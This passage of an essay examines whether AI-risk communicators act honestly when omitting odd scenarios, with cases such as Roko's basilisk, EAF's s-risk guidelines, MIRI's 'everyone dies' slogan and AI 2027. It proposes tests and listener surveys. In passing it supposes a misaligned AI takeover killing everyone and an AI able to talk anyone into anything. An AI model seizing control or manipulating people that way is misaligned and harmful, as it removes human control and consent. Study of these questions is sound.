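| S-risk guidelines | EAF | The view that the future may be bad overall | It could inspire violence and harm cooperation | Only after Knutsson's criticism | Accusations of secret influence |
| "Everyone dies" | Duleba, for MIRI | Stored brain scans and possible survivors | Scans would use up credibility and reassure nobody; survivors were implausible | In public comments, but not in the slogan | A long dispute about the word "everyone" |
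| *AI 2027* | Kokotajlo and colleagues | An AI that can talk anyone into anything | They were unsure of it, and it makes readers sceptical | In a note beside the story | No known dispute about the omission |
| Briefings for lawmakers | García Martínez, for ControlAI | Exotic outcomes and stories of how people would die | She wanted lawmakers to follow and repeat the argument | Her published account describes what she told them | A third of the lawmakers backed the campaign |

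The next table applies the other three tests. The answers are estimates because nobody surveyed the listeners. Brain scans and living survivors appear separately because their answers differ.

| What the speaker left out | Would it change a decision? | Would listeners feel misled? | Did the speaker answer questions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roko's basilisk | Possibly, for people choosing an AI's goals | Yes, and some complained about the deletions | Only partly, and mostly years later |
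| Simulation shutdown | Rarely, except on tests and simulations | Probably not | Nobody seems to have asked |
| A bad future overall | Yes, for people choosing which cause to support | Probably, if they knew about the guidelines | On the guidelines, but not on the grant |
| Brain scans | Hardly ever | Probably not | Yes |
| Living survivors | Yes, for some people | Some would | Yes |
| A superhumanly persuasive AI | Possibly | No, because the note tells them | The note answers the obvious question |
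| Exotic outcomes in briefings | Seldom, except for s-risks | Probably not | She reports no such question |

Nobody in these cases has admitted to saying something they believed was false. The two worst disputes, over the basilisk and the s-risk guidelines, began when people discovered that someone had been controlling what they could read. In both, critics suspected worse motives than they could prove, and Yudkowsky and EAF made that suspicion easy by not explaining themselves in public at the start.

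By contrast, Kokotajlo and colleagues explained their omission next to the story, and the omission caused no trouble. This fits Schneider's advice about giving readers somewhere to look. But six cases are too few to establish a rule, and Pamlin and Armstrong don't seem to have suffered for disclosing nothing about simulation.

The cases also differ in whether the omission helped the speaker's argument. Kokotajlo and colleagues made their AI less frightening than they thought it might be, so readers have little reason to suspect them of manipulation. MIRI's slogan is more alarming because it leaves out the possibility of survivors, which is one reason Greenblatt wanted MIRI to defend it. EAF's omission made s-risk research more acceptable to other groups and to large funders. None of this proves bad faith, but a speaker who benefits from leaving something out has more reason to disclose it.

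Yudkowsky's case also differs because he wanted to protect his readers. A person can reasonably ask a doctor not to tell them something upsetting, but LessWrong's readers had made no such request. He could have posted a short notice saying that he had removed a post because it upset some readers, didn't believe its argument, and would rather not discuss variants. Readers would then have known what he was withholding and why. MIRI also kept quiet about another danger for a long time. Duleba wrote that people there had avoided discussing how powerful AI could become because they feared encouraging others to build it faster, and that they changed their minds once so many companies were building it anyway.

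### Why "everyone dies" is the hardest case

Someone who never mentions simulations has made no claim about them. But saying that everyone will die means claiming that nobody will survive. A speaker who says this while thinking survivors are likely has gone beyond omission and said something they believe is probably false.

People often round off probabilities. A participant in the MIRI discussion thought that someone who is 99.99 per cent sure of an event may say that it will happen, provided they are honest about the number when it comes up. Greenblatt set a lower threshold and thought it reasonable and honest to say that a misaligned AI takeover will kill literally everyone if the speaker puts the chance of that above 75 per cent. Bensinger was stricter than Greenblatt and would not have made the claim if he saw a 10 per cent chance of even a small human future.

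So Greenblatt and Bensinger disagreed mainly about the facts rather than about what honesty requires. Greenblatt also doubted that Yudkowsky and Soares really put the chance above 75 per cent. The same sentence could therefore be honest from Bensinger and dishonest from a colleague who expects survivors, which is awkward for an institution that wants all its staff to use one message.

The word "die" causes a further difficulty. Most listeners would probably agree with Soares that someone whose body an AI has burned is dead, even if the AI kept a scan of them. But nobody would call people dead if they were living in an alien zoo, a scenario Soares did not confidently rule out.

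How much detail listeners want is a separate matter. One participant in the MIRI discussion expected newcomers to want to know above all that extinction was possible. The participant thought that hearing an AI might later simulate them as pets for a day every billion years would not relieve them, and that they would wish the speaker had left it out because it took so much time away from discussing extinction. This is probably true of the pet scenario, but it isn't a reason to leave out a good chance of surviving the takeover.

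MIRI can fix most of this by adding "with high probability", as Yudkowsky and Soares do in their book's online supplement. The phrase is short, sounds ordinary and doesn't require anyone to mention aliens. Greenblatt would still object, because he thinks the probability is too high, but he and the listener would then know exactly which claim to dispute.

### Who should apply the tests

An obvious objection to these tests is that speakers will apply them to themselves. They must judge what would change a listener's decision and what would make a listener feel misled, and a speaker who already thinks a scenario is irrelevant will assume that listeners agree. Duleba expected brain scans to reassure nobody. EAF's staff thought most of the writers they consulted favoured the guidelines. In experiments by Rogers and colleagues, people who paltered failed to foresee how badly others would think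 of them.

The objection is right about speakers who apply the tests alone. However, the questions are about the listener, so the speaker can check the answers. After a briefing, an adviser could give lawmakers a short list of the scenarios left out and ask, anonymously, whether any of them would have changed their minds or should have come up. Suppose the adviser asks $n$ lawmakers and none says yes. If the true share who would say yes is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5 per cent when

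$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

García Martínez briefed more than 70 lawmakers. If she had asked 70 of them and none had objected, she could have been fairly confident that fewer than about 4 per cent of similar lawmakers would object. Politicians tend to be polite, so even one angry answer would be worth following up.

A speaker can also ask an opponent which omissions would mislead. Greenblatt is better placed than anyone at MIRI to say which omissions make its message misleading, and Knutsson could have told EAF in advance how the guidelines would look to an outsider. Opponents would raise too many objections, and the speaker need not accept them all. But a speaker who can't explain to a critic why a scenario is irrelevant probably shouldn't leave it out as irrelevant when talking to a lawmaker who has never heard of it.

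Speakers can answer questions and disclose what they left out, whatever they consider relevant. Someone who considers the simulation argument worthless can still list it on a web page among the possibilities that colleagues take seriously. The page would be useful even if very few lawmakers read it, because journalists and rival experts would.

Some bias toward leaving strange scenarios out will remain. If a speaker sincerely thinks a scenario is irrelevant, checks with a few listeners and turns out to be wrong, they have made a mistake but haven't deceived anyone. People fascinated by acausal trade have the opposite bias. They will overestimate how much a minister needs to know about it, and could use up the whole meeting on it.
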